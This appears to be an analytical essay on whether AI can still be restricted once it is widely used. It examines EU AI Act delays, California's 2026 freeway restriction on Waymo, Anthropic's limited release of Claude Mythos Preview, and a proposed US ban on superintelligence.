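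Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes how investment could entrench AI. Finance pays for data centres, data centres make more capable systems possible, and hopes of higher productivity attract more finance. He wants governments to correct problems before organisations build their routines around the technology. But he presents these as ideas for other researchers to test, so they don't establish that investors already have this kind of influence.

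### What users could lose

OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By late September, ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to company figures reported in ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

People also seem to rely on ChatGPT more over time. Six months after signing up, users send about 50% more messages a day and use it for nearly twice as many kinds of work, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). If OpenAI counted only people who stayed, though, these averages may have risen partly because the least interested users left.

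Usage figures are weak evidence about the politics of restricting chatbots. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports a February survey in which 44% of American adults said they ever use ChatGPT. The share was 61% among people under 30 and 19% among those aged 65 or over, who are much more likely to vote than the younger group. "Ever use" also includes people who have used it only once, and Pew's figures don't measure how many people would oppose a candidate who wanted to restrict chatbots.

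Users can also change products fairly easily. eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* cites estimates that monthly users of Claude's app grew by 640% in a year and Meta AI's by 973%, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. Banning all chatbots would be far more unpopular than banning one, because most users of a single banned chatbot could switch to another, much as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude.

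### Europe's delays

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that sell or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for some systems and August 2028 for others.

The European Commission's move to postpone the EU's AI rules is better evidence of political influence than share prices or user counts, because more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had called for a two-year pause in July 2025. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, so the Commission had a practical reason to postpone the rules even without lobbying.

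A delay can also weaken the eventual rules. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. If companies sold 1,000 such systems a year, postponing the start by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, would add more than 1,300 systems to the exempt group. Their owners would have a reason to avoid redesigning them and to oppose ending the exemption.

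### Driverless cars on California's freeways

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began offering some customers driverless freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). California ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways on 11 November 2026.

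Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars had repeatedly driven into roadworks, and the next month it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

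On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt and no car had hit anything, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the freeway restriction applies to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its permit to carry passengers. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

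The DMV imposed this restriction within a week of the incidents, when people were already using the service every day. It caused fairly little disruption, because passengers can still take a slower route through city streets or find a human driver. According to CBS News, Waymo had reported more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, but it hasn't said how many used freeways.

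Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that were also true on freeways, some passengers who switched to human drivers because of the order would be in more danger. This harm would be less visible than the video of a Waymo trying to get past the police, because nobody could identify the people affected.

### Why a permit makes late restriction cheaper

California could act quickly because driverless cars need a permit. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. If the department finds an imminent hazard, it can restrict the permit at once. The company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must supply data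 on how it has fixed the problem.

California's rules keep the cars off the road while the company makes its case for returning, whereas an ordinary law usually lets a product stay on sale until the government has built a case against it. Waymo therefore has a strong reason to produce the evidence quickly, and the state can protect the public in the meantime without passing a new law.

The department can also impose narrower restrictions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April that the department could now limit a company's fleet size, or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars operate. Officials might hesitate to act if their only option were to shut down the whole service. They can still use that harsher penalty. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its permits for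 both driverless testing and passenger service, according to the California State Assembly.

The threat of losing a permit can also discourage a company from relying too heavily on one way of working. Suppose a restriction would cost a company $100 million, or only $20 million if it had kept a fallback, such as trained drivers and good routes on city streets. If the fallback costs $5 million a year, it is worth paying for when the company thinks the chance of a restriction each year is above about 6%. If regulators never used their power, the company might stop expecting a restriction and drop the fallback, and a later restriction would then cost it the full $100 million.

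Armed forces could borrow this idea by approving a targeting system for one year at a time, and renewing the approval only if the system's error rate stayed low and staff could still work without it. However, a defence ministry would be judging a system it wanted to use itself, whereas the DMV doesn't run a taxi company. Permits make a restriction easier to impose, but they do little to reduce military rivalry. California didn't face that problem, because it had no reason to fear that a neighbouring state would gain a military advantage from driverless taxis.

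### Uses that Europe prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, and employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The act also prohibits social scoring that leads to unfair treatment, and predicting from someone's personality or profile alone that they will commit a crime. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

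Some of these restrictions came late. The American company Clearview AI, for instance, had already collected billions of photographs of faces. Unlike the rules for high-risk software, the prohibitions have no exemption for older systems, and the Commission's proposal to postpone other rules didn't suspend the prohibitions.

But most people and businesses lost little. Employers that can't use software to read their workers' moods can still ask them how they feel, and the companies that make general-purpose models can sell them for thousands of other purposes. Governments kept more of the uses they valued highly. Police may still use live facial recognition in public places in certain cases, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

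### Limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. The company gave it to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In June, Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less clear how much better it was at finding them.

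On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A narrower limit on certain uses thus replaced the limit on access, which had lasted about two months.

The first limit was easy to impose because it came before release, when no member of the public had to give anything up. But it wasn't binding, because Anthropic had chosen it and could end it at any time. The company may have released Fable 5 because its safeguards had improved, because it needed the income, or both. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

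Other developers also limit how long one company can restrict a capability. In October, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable model was six to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. It was therefore about as capable at hacking as the leading models of March or April, when Anthropic was deciding what to do with Mythos Preview. Matching Mythos might take longer because it was ahead of the trend. Even so, a company acting alone can probably delay wide access by months rather than years.

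A few months can still be useful if defenders fix their software in that time. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring about the release of Fable 5. But a poll of households could easily miss attacks on companies or governments, and it can't separate the effect of the early limit from that of the later safeguards.

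### A proposed ban on superintelligence

Neither California nor the EU has prevented companies from developing more capable AI. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

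Congress has not passed the bill, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" because Republicans controlled Congress and legislators had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Some current employees of AI companies, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, supported it. Its failure would not by itself show that AI has become too widespread to restrict, because opponents might reject so broad a ban even if AI had few users. Few politicians would have taken the proposal seriously before millions of people had tried a chatbot.

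Reason magazine objected in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, that the bill would outlaw systems people already use. The worry is reasonable, because the sponsors' own summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The summary doesn't specify how many tasks, or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Today's best models would arguably meet the definition if it means an average person doing office work.

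The wording of the definition determines who would lose under the bill. If it covered only future systems, investors and developers would bear most of the losses, and people could keep using ChatGPT. If it also covered current models, the new agency would have to supervise their destruction, and more than a billion people could lose a tool they use every week. A broad definition may be safer if officials can't tell in advance which model will be dangerous, but it gives far more people a reason to oppose the bill.

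Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and he wants the next Congress to make it a priority, according to Reason. Ordinary users would barely notice such a ban at first, but AI companies would, because their researchers increasingly use AI to write code. Epoch AI reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. If the ban covered that work, it would already come late, and the companies would have more to give up each month Congress waited.
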